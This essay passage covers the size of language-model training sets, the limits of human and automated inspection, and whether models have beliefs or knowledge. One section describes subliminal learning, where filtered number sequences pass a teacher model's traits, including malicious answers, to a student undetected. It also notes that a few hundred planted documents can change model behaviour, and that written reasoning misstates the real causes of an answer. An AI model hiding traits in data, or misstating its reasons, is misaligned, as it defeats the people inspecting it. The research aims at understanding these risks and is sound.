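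Other developers have disclosed larger training sets this year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would take a person 594,000 years to read. Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion for its model MAI-Thinking-1. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) used more than 20 trillion tokens even for a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters.

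The largest token counts include pictures and sound, so they don't convert into reading time. Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, announced that it can scale its training data to around 100 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA reports that MiniMax's M3 model trained on about that many. Token counts also depend on how a developer's software splits up text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but estimates that other developers' software would have counted more than 15 trillion in the same data.

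Until recently, each document had at least one human reader, the person who wrote it, but language models now write some documents. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of text by machine while preparing data for the Trinity models. To make most of this text, software selected good web pages and a language model rewrote them, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a teacher. Developers also train on one another's collections. About 70 percent of Motif 3's data came from collections that NVIDIA had published, so its developers relied on trillions of tokens that another company's software had chosen or written.

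### Ten bits a second

Reading faster wouldn't let people inspect much more of the data. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains that the lower figure measures how fast a person determines the outcome of a task from among all the possible outcomes. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Hitting a key harder doesn't raise the rate, because the text is the same. For reading, Xie and Alanwar report a range of 28 to 45 bits a second from the same survey, and say that comprehension suffers above it.

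Both of Zheng and Meister's figures are open to dispute. For the senses, Xie and Alanwar also cite an estimate that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, a hundredth of the billion-bit figure, and they consider all such numbers accurate only to within about a factor of ten. For behaviour, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view accounts for most of the information a person handles. Jiang adds that people may have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never reaches their behaviour, though nobody has measured such a stream.

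These objections do little to help someone who has to read 17 trillion tokens. Reading is deliberate, and researchers have measured its speed directly. A person can see a whole page at a glance without taking in what it says.

People take in at least as much data as models do. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates, in a calculation that Xie and Alanwar repeat, that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through her eyes, fifty times as much as the text in the largest training sets. She can't inspect those data either, and nobody can list the sights from which she learned what a dog looks like.

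### Data that nobody will ever see

Particle physicists have faced this problem for decades. In the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second. Recording everything one of its big detectors registers would require storing tens of terabytes a second, which no storage system could manage. Each detector therefore has an automatic *trigger* that selects which crossings to record.

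The trigger works in two stages. Custom electronics first select about 100,000 crossings a second, taking a few microseconds over each and keeping mostly those with signs of high energy, such as a fast electron. Software then examines these more closely and saves at most a few thousand a second. The trigger permanently discards the other 99.99 percent of all crossings before anyone can look at them.

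This works because physicists have a theory of what they are looking for. They had calculated how a Higgs boson would decay, and they set the triggers to keep collisions that showed those decays. But a particle that left an unexpected trace might fail every test, and nobody would know. To guard against this, physicists also save some crossings at random. The team at CMS, one of the two largest detectors, has added a neural network that learned what ordinary crossings look like and keeps those that look different.

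Developers of language models can at least store their data and go back to it, but they have no comparable theory of which documents will matter.

### What a sample can show

The easiest way to learn about a large collection is to read a random sample of it. If a fraction *p* of the documents are of a certain kind, a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one document in a million is of that kind, a sample of 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, a person must read about 3/*p* documents. The reading times below assume 500 words per document and the same eight-hour days.

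| Share of the collection | Documents for a 95% chance of catching one | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | just over a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 13 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 36 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3,600 years |

In a collection of this size, even a kind of document that occurs once in a million can affect the model. If the documents in Trinity Large's training set average 1,000 tokens, there are 17 billion of them, and 17,000 are of that kind. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed only about 1,000 exposures to a fact to store it as well as they could, and a few hundred planted documents can be enough to change how a model behaves.

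Samples are much better at measuring what is common. If a tenth of the documents are advertisements, a random 10,000 will almost always put the share between 9.4 and 10.6 percent, however big the collection is. NVIDIA checked some of its datasets for bias by sampling 3,000 items from each. Depending on the dataset, between 64 and 99 percent of the items didn't explicitly mention anyone's age, gender, ethnicity or similar category. In two collections of documents, "male" appeared more often than "female", and "White" made up 43 to 44 percent of the mentions of ethnicity. A sample of 3,000 is large enough to estimate proportions like these, but as the table shows, it is only likely to include kinds of document that make up at least one in a thousand.

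### Software that reads in people's place

A program can run a test on every document in a collection. Nearly all inspection of training data now works this way, and what it finds depends on the test.

The simplest tests look for fixed patterns. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, describes software that finds email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers in the text its developers collected and replaces them with placeholders. Such software would miss a phrase like "the dentist who lives above the bakery in our village", which identifies someone to the neighbours. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the developers of Metis-1.6 compared all their training text with the questions they planned to test the model on, so that it couldn't score well by having seen the answers. They searched for matching runs of 13 tokens, which finds copied questions but can miss reworded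 or translated ones.

Pattern matching can also remove text that should have been kept. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of web text from which Google had dropped every page that contained a word on a list of obscene or offensive terms. The list had removed 42 percent of the documents that dialect-guessing software classified as African American English, but only 6.2 percent of those it classified as the English of white Americans. Someone who read only the finished collection could not have noticed what was missing.

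*Classifiers* are more flexible. These models learn from examples to sort documents, for instance into good and bad writing, and can recognise a kind of text even in wording that nobody listed. NVIDIA used them to grade English web pages but had no reliable ones for the 15 other languages it collected, so it used simple rules for those. But a classifier is itself a product of training, and people can check only a sample of its decisions, so they may miss its rare mistakes just as they may miss rare documents.

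*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) used software to audit RedPajama, a widely used collection of text, and found that about half its documents were duplicates. A team of readers who each saw a different part would have had little chance of discovering this.

Developers trained image generators on LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion captioned images. In 2023, when the list had been public for well over a year, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 3,226 entries suspected of being child sexual abuse material. That is about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of 10,000 entries would have missed all of them more than 99 percent of the time. Thiel relied largely on comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material. He considered the count too low, partly because this method can't detect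 images that nobody has catalogued.

NVIDIA found in its own audits that some of the models it used to write training examples occasionally produced reasoning and answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalist narratives. It removed every example that matched certain keywords and text patterns. This was sensible, but the filter would miss slanted answers that matched none of them.

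### Searching and tracing

Search engines for training data let people look up any phrase in a collection. One such tool, infini-gram, makes a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find a phrase, it goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase would come earlier or later, and discards the half that can't contain it. Repeating this about 40 times is enough to search 600 billion tokens.

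*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes an index of about that size, built from 14 public sources, including scientific papers, Reddit discussions, novels and news. It stands in for the training data of language models, because most developers don't publish theirs. Finding a phrase in the index suggests that a model may have been trained on it, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the model wasn't, since the real training set may be fifty times as large.

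The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does publish the training data of its OLMo models, so people can search the data itself. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the trillions of tokens the model learned from. Within seconds, the tool picks out the long and unusual stretches and shows the user the documents they appear in.

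The tool is useful for finding out whether a model is reciting. It doesn't show why the model gave its answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes. If a model writes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, thousands of documents may contain nearly the same sentence, and any of them, or none in particular, may have influenced the answer. If the model has combined facts from several documents and put them in its own words, the tool may find nothing. Searching also requires somebody to think of what to look for.

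People who can't search a training set must rely on what its developer chooses to publish about it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checks developers' disclosures against criteria such as whether they give the size of the data, the share of each main language, and a breakdown by subject more specific than "internet data". A developer could meet all of these criteria and still leave people with little idea of what the documents contain. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is more open than most and lists its training data by name and size, but its summary describes the largest set, 8.37 terabytes, only as "Reasoning, planning, games, rewrites". Even developers can lack basic facts about their data, as in NVIDIA's list of datasets, which gives the models used for four of them as "Unknown".

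### Would reading be enough?

All these tools, like the imaginary army of readers, rely on the assumption that a careful enough reader could find in a document whatever it teaches a model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which this was false.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI, to love owls. They gave this model, the teacher, a few numbers at a time and asked it to continue the sequence. A program removed every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then trained a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had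 no such effect.

The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained the teacher, a larger model called GPT-4.1, to write insecure code. Such training was already known to make models give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They again kept only the teacher's number sequences, and this time also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave malicious answers to nearly 10 percent of a set of harmless questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

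The numbers do not seem to have contained a code for the trait. Language models that Cloud and colleagues asked to examine the sequences couldn't reliably detect it. A model also did not come to prefer owls when it read the sequences as part of a question, without being trained on them. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, meaning the trained networks they started from. For example, training Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not give it GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. If the numbers had been a code for "owl", they should have worked on other models too.

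The frost model, *M* = *a* × *S* + *b*, shows how this can happen. In the earlier example of a training step, data from one cold evening changed its parameters from *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0 to *a* = 0.26 and *b* = −0.06. Suppose the adjusted model is the teacher and the student is a copy with the old parameters. For a sunset temperature of ten degrees, the teacher forecasts 2.54 and the student forecasts 5. The student gets only the teacher's forecast, and no data about the cold evening, when the temperature at sunset was four degrees.

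One step of gradient descent, this time subtracting 1/200 of each slope, changes the student's *a* to about 0.25 and its *b* to about −0.02. Its forecast for a four-degree evening drops from 2 to 0.99, almost the same as the teacher's 0.98. The student has learned what the teacher learned from that evening, even though its only data point was for a different temperature.

Suppose instead that the student starts from *a* = 1 and *b* = −5. It also forecasts 5 for a ten-degree sunset, so it makes the same adjustments. But its forecast for four degrees goes from −1 to about −2, further from the teacher's. The effect of the same lesson therefore depends on the student's starting parameters.

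Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single, very small training step. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did, imitating the teacher on any inputs moves it towards what the teacher learned, or at least no further away. They also tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student trained only on random noise, to imitate only teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits, correctly identified more than half of a set of real digits, but it failed when it started from different parameters.

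The theorem doesn't establish how strong the effect is in a large model after thousands of training steps, and later work suggests that it is fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of the training mostly removed the effect, and even rephrasing the requests for numbers was usually enough to do the same. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the common technique of training a small adapter instead of the whole model. It also points out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the original results hard to interpret. LoRA can't fully explain the effect, because the digit experiment didn't involve adapters, but a digit recogniser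 is very different from a language model.

This kind of transfer requires a shared base model, which also limits the danger. It seems unlikely for much of the machine-written text in NVIDIA's collections, which came from models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose base models differ from NVIDIA's own. The risk is higher when a developer adjusts a model, has it write training examples, and then trains another copy of the same base model on them. Someone could read every example and find nothing wrong, because the effect depends on the examples and the starting parameters together.

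## Whether what a model has learned is knowledge

After training, the small frost model forecasts a minimum of minus one whenever the temperature at sunset is four degrees. Suppose it is usually right. Few people would say that it knows there will be frost, but it isn't obvious what it lacks. On the classical analysis, knowing that something is so requires belief, truth and justification, and the model might lack any of them. Language models are a harder case, because they answer questions in sentences, give reasons, and sometimes keep the same answer when a person disputes it.

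### Does a model believe anything?

The simplest argument that a language model has no knowledge is that it only predicts the next token. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made this argument about bare language models in 2022. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that it confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, but people have many true beliefs because these were useful. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text. This reply shows only that a model could have beliefs, and researchers still need evidence that one does.

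In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers recover whole propositions from a model, together with the attitude it takes to each. Philosophers call belief and desire *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude to a proposition. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because a system that represents a war might be predicting one or aiming at one. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of these attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning and then the judgement, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move wins. Nobody can produce such a log yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

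Belief in the ordinary sense may require a mind, and people disagree about whether machines have minds. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining *generalised* attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. Philosophers mostly rely on two principles to work out what a state inside a system represents. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under the use principle, what it represents depends on how the system uses it.

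One experiment that Chalmers discusses shows how far a language model can satisfy the use principle. Researchers found the place in a model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they adjusted the parameters there until it answered "Rome". This had only some of the effects that a change in belief would have. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when the researchers gave it "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower.

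Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to be right.
- **Coherence:** a model that accepts "Paris is in France" rejects "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the model's beliefs works for cities, numbers and plants.
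- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing text, so changing it changes what the model writes.

To read a network's beliefs, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small separate model that learns to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from some of the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing the sentence. On a set of common facts, one early kind of probe was right more than 80 percent of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that its developers had used sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, which is about chance. The probe had learned to detect something that accompanied truth in the original sentences. This is hard to rule out for other probes too, because on almost any list of settled facts, the true statements are also the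 ones most Westerners believe.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked only at what models do, not at their activations. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability *p* should accept when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above one third. Other questions set the same threshold in different words, for example by treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

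If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single number should predict all 16 of its answers. For the most capable models, it largely did. Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. Their predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions depended on the wording. When the question described a bet, they often acted only at a higher probability.

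Part of a model's belief seems to belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. In the same experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and about half of the variation in the resulting probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

Knowledge should also be stable. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions are fine as long as they stay, but tend to run away until someone ties them down. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to measure this. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable. They took each statement a model accepted, combined it with every other statement the model didn't reject,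 and counted how often the model still accepted the original statement. Across 12 models, the typical share was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for medical facts. They then had someone repeatedly dispute the model's answers. Among beliefs that started equally strong, the less stable ones shifted more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. These measurements rely on probes, so Herrmann and Levinstein's worry applies to them too.

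Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. If the sceptic means that belief requires consciousness, no experiment on a model's answers will settle the question. But there is now good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs in a weaker sense, as fairly stable states that guide what they say and do.

### Facts that a model does not state

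*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's answers reveal only part of what it has learned, even though they should reveal what it has learned if beliefs guide what it writes. The researchers asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product, and which label released a record. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one by hand if it was missing.

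They paired right answers to a question with wrong ones, and defined a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as how likely it is to write the answer or to call it true when asked, or from a probe on its activations. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, so it couldn't simply have learned the answers.

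One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which misled Gemma, a model from Google. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right, so there were eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma would write them put the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

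Across all questions, the probe detected on average 40 percent more knowledge than the best outside score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to write it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 percent when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

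Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison fits when a model recognises an answer it rarely produces, since a person in that state usually recognises the word on hearing it. It fits less well when only the probe distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The activations then satisfy the information principle, but the model does not visibly use the difference. It seems better to say that such a model contains the information than that it believes the fact. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies correct answers, although ranking rival answers to one question is a harder test than sorting unrelated sentences into true and false.

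### Predicting well from a wrong picture

Anyone who knows the right answers can check whether a model's answers are true, but it is harder to check the picture of the world behind them, because a wrong picture can still give useful predictions. Ptolemy's astronomy placed the earth at the centre of the universe, and people used it for over a thousand years to predict where the planets would appear. Researchers have therefore studied networks trained on small artificial worlds, where they know exactly what a correct picture would contain.

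One of these worlds is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a row of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to predict legal moves with very high accuracy.

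Li's team then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were right more than nine times in ten. The team also altered the activations so that the probes would detect a different disc on some square, and the model began to predict moves that fit the altered board. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to meet both principles, since it matches the real board and the model uses it to predict moves.

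The first probes had to be small neural networks, because simpler ones that only add up weighted activations did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The model recorded squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever was about to move, while the researchers had first looked for black and white, the labels that people use. Simple probes worked well with the "mine" and "yours" labels. Storing the board this way is efficient because the same calculation serves both players. Later work has mostly supported the original finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven families of language model, and *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that other researchers have found similar representations in models that play chess.

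Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a very different result with planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions but not to explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa's team tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

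The team then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one group of solar systems the best match was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. Other groups gave different formulas, all nonsensical. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly did recover Newton's law.

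None of this makes the network's predictions false. If it can know anything, it can know where a planet will be next week. But it doesn't know the law of gravity, and people who judged it only by its predictions might have assumed it did.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello by giving them new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, so different games leading to the same board should get the same answer. A network of the type used in most language models scored 0.70 out of 1 for this consistency, the same as an untrained network. Networks trained to draw the board often produced drawings that had mistakes but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. These networks had apparently kept only as much information about the board as they needed to find legal moves.

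This doesn't contradict the probe results. A network may keep track of the board for the task it was trained on but not use that information for other tasks, much as some people can walk home from anywhere in town but can't sketch a map. The claim that "Othello-GPT knows the board" is therefore true in a narrower sense than it sounds.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with planets largely on how Vafa's team set up the task. The team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made every interval a separate token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added a little random noise during training. When they gave a network 100 past positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly, and when they gave it just two,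 the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

The same kind of network can therefore learn Kepler's picture or Newton's, depending on its input. The ellipse networks also made better long-range predictions because noise affected them less, so a developer who chose the network with the lowest error would have chosen Kepler's. Liu and colleagues limited their networks to two positions because they already knew what Newton's law requires. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't have had that guidance.

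### A dependable process or good reasons?

Philosophers disagree most about the third condition, justification. Reliabilists, among them Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. This explains how toddlers and dogs can know things even though they can't give reasons. Others insist that a knower must have reasons. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man, Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the president is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought Norman obviously doesn't know this, because from Norman's own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch.

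A trained network is a lot like Norman, and this can matter in medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a case from the 1990s. Researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a neural network scored 0.86 and a simple statistical model 0.77. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

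Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The simple model had learned this pattern, and the neural network probably had too. The researchers chose the simple model for use on patients because they could see everything it had learned, whereas they could only guess what else the network had picked up.

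The network predicted deaths more dependably than the other models, and its forecasts were right for patients who received the usual care, so a reliabilist could say it knew that a patient with asthma would probably survive. But the hospitals meant to use the forecasts to decide who would receive that care, and the same process would have been dangerously wrong for that purpose. Reliabilists call this sort of difficulty the generality problem. A belief's reliability depends on how broadly one describes the process that produced it, and their theory doesn't specify which description is right.

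The answer is clearer if knowledge requires a reason. A doctor who knows why patients with asthma survived can tell that the pattern won't hold if hospitals send such patients home. The network had no such reason, so on this view it didn't know. But someone can have a reason without having an explanation. Doctors knew that aspirin relieves pain for decades before anyone discovered how, because they had seen it work in many patients. A good track record could likewise be a reason to trust the network, but only the people who tested the network would have that reason.

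Caruana's team later trained a readable model on the same patients, and it predicted about as well as much less readable ones. It too had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk, and it had done the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, but experts could now see these patterns and remove them.

In that case people could understand the pattern once they had seen it, but with images they sometimes can't. Researchers had known for some years that they could make a network mistake one object for another by changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Many thought this was a malfunction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the network was responding to genuine patterns, which it called *non-robust features*. These predict well what a picture shows, but a tiny change to the picture can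 reverse them, and they mean nothing to people.

In one experiment, the team altered photographs until a network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A picture that any human would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures recognised unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns that made the first network classify a picture as a cat must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats.

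Researchers have since narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, that a useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, such as without labels, and concludes that non-robust features mostly fail it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered pictures that exploit such features from those that exploit a flaw in a single network, so the older view was partly right. The remaining claim is that a network can rely on real patterns in its data that no person would recognise as a reason for anything.

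Unlike an image classifier, a language model can write out its reasons. Chalmers cites a 2023 finding by Miles Turpin and colleagues that models' written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer. Such reasoning may still contain a good argument, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on what led the model to write it. But people who think knowledge requires reasons usually want the belief to be based on those reasons, which is difficult to establish for a model. Herrmann and Levinstein leave reasonableness out of their standards partly because it is much harder to test than accuracy. They doubt that anyone could say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the internet.

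A reliabilist can therefore say that a model has knowledge under the conditions where someone has shown it to be dependable. Those who think knowledge requires reasons will say that most models have no knowledge. Both could accept that models have weak knowledge, which Goldman and Frické describe as true belief without justification, if they accept the thin sense of belief.

### Knowing more than one can tell

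If knowing something strictly required being able to give reasons for it, much human knowledge would not qualify either. Michael Polanyi gave the example of a familiar face, which people can pick out from a thousand others without being able to say how. He summed up such tacit knowledge as "we know more than we can tell". The old farmhand who predicts frost by the feel of the evening also has tacit knowledge.

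In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) extend the idea to machines. Chatterji is the chief economist of OpenAI, though the company didn't support the work. They argue that a system that learns from data instead of following written rules acquires *tacit machine knowledge*, which is as hard to put into words as the human kind. But while an apprentice may need years beside a master to pick up what the master can't explain, anyone with access to a trained model can copy all of its knowledge without understanding any of it.

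Their main example is Giuseppe, a program that the Chilean food company NotCo uses to imitate animal products with plants. Giuseppe generated a recipe for a milk substitute containing pineapple and cabbage, a combination the company's chefs were unlikely to think of, and in 2020 the product reached Whole Foods stores across the United States. An earlier recipe included dill, which turned the milk green. Something in the data had made dill look suitable, but nobody had thought to record that milk shouldn't be green. Chefs now taste and correct Giuseppe's recipes, and the company feeds their judgements back into the program.

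In 2007 the sociologists Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins objected to this way of talking in the case of a home bread-making machine. According to a famous story in management theory, its designers had captured a master baker's tacit skill at kneading dough. Ribeiro and Collins replied that the machine only reproduces certain movements, and that the people around it, who choose the ingredients and judge the loaf, supply the rest of what a baker knows. Chatterji and colleagues mention this criticism and say that their argument doesn't depend on the baker's skill being in the machine. But they also say that Giuseppe embodies tacit knowledge, and the green milk suggests that the people in the kitchen still had a good part of the relevant knowledge.

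A simpler objection is that being hard to put into words can't be enough to make something knowledge. An old shoe fits its owner's foot in ways that nobody could fully describe, but it doesn't know anything about feet. The farmhand, unlike the shoe, has knowledge because he judges new evenings correctly, including some unlike any he has seen before. By this standard, Othello-GPT knows how to pick legal moves, since it does so in games that weren't in its training data.

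These cases best support the claim that models have know-how. Know-how doesn't require reasons, and people can test for it directly by giving the model new tasks. Intellectualists will object that know-how consists of knowing facts, which would bring back all the earlier difficulties. The ability may also be narrower than its name suggests. Vafa's network could predict orbits but not calculate forces, though the two abilities go together for a physicist.

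### Knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper argued that knowledge can exist without a knower. In a 1967 lecture, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", he distinguished the physical world and the world of mental states from a third world, which contains theories, problems and arguments. He held that the contents of this third world are objective knowledge whether or not anyone believes them. One of his examples was a series of books of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed, perhaps to fifty decimal places. Libraries might find the books too cumbersome to use, and many of the figures might never be read, but Popper held that each figure would still be objective knowledge.

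A trained model seems to fit Popper's description of objective knowledge, since a computer produced its parameters and nobody has read them. Objective knowledge doesn't require belief or justification. Strictly, it doesn't require truth either, because Popper included mistaken theories. Anyone who thinks that knowledge must be true can apply his idea only to the model's true contents.

The usual objection is that a book without readers is just paper with ink on it, and contains knowledge only because people could read it. Popper partly agreed, requiring that somebody be able, in principle, to understand the book, even if nobody ever does. The tables meet this condition. An entry giving the logarithm of 2 as 0.30103 uses a notation that people agreed on and is true or false by itself, unlike a single parameter in a large network. The two parameters of the frost model also pass Popper's test,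 because anyone who knows the formula can read the rule from them. Whether the parameters of a language model pass depends on how much of their content people can decipher.

Once a model has written a sentence, anybody can check it, as they can a printed logarithm. But a fact that stays inside the model is harder to get at than Popper's unread figures, because a reader who wants a particular logarithm can open the right volume and look it up. Gekhman's team found that Gemma could tell "Volvo Buses" from the wrong answers, but they already knew the answer and had put it on the list themselves.

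## What opacity is, and why a model's builders are not exempt

Google publishes the parameters of its Gemma models, so Gekhman's team could repeat any of Gemma's calculations and look at every number along the way. They still had to train a probe to find out whether Gemma could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Philosophers call such a system *opaque*, though the word misleadingly suggests that something blocks the view. The team could see all the numbers but couldn't tell what they meant.

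### Opaque to whom, and for what?

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations rather than machine learning. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person at a certain time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". He says little about which elements those are. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests that they are the ones a person could cite to explain why the system did what it did. More simply, a system is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the facts about it that matter for explaining or justifying what it does.

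The word "all" makes Humphreys's definition very strict, since hardly anyone knows every relevant fact about even a refrigerator. It seems best to treat opacity as a matter of degree, and Humphreys mentions that one could define partial and full versions.

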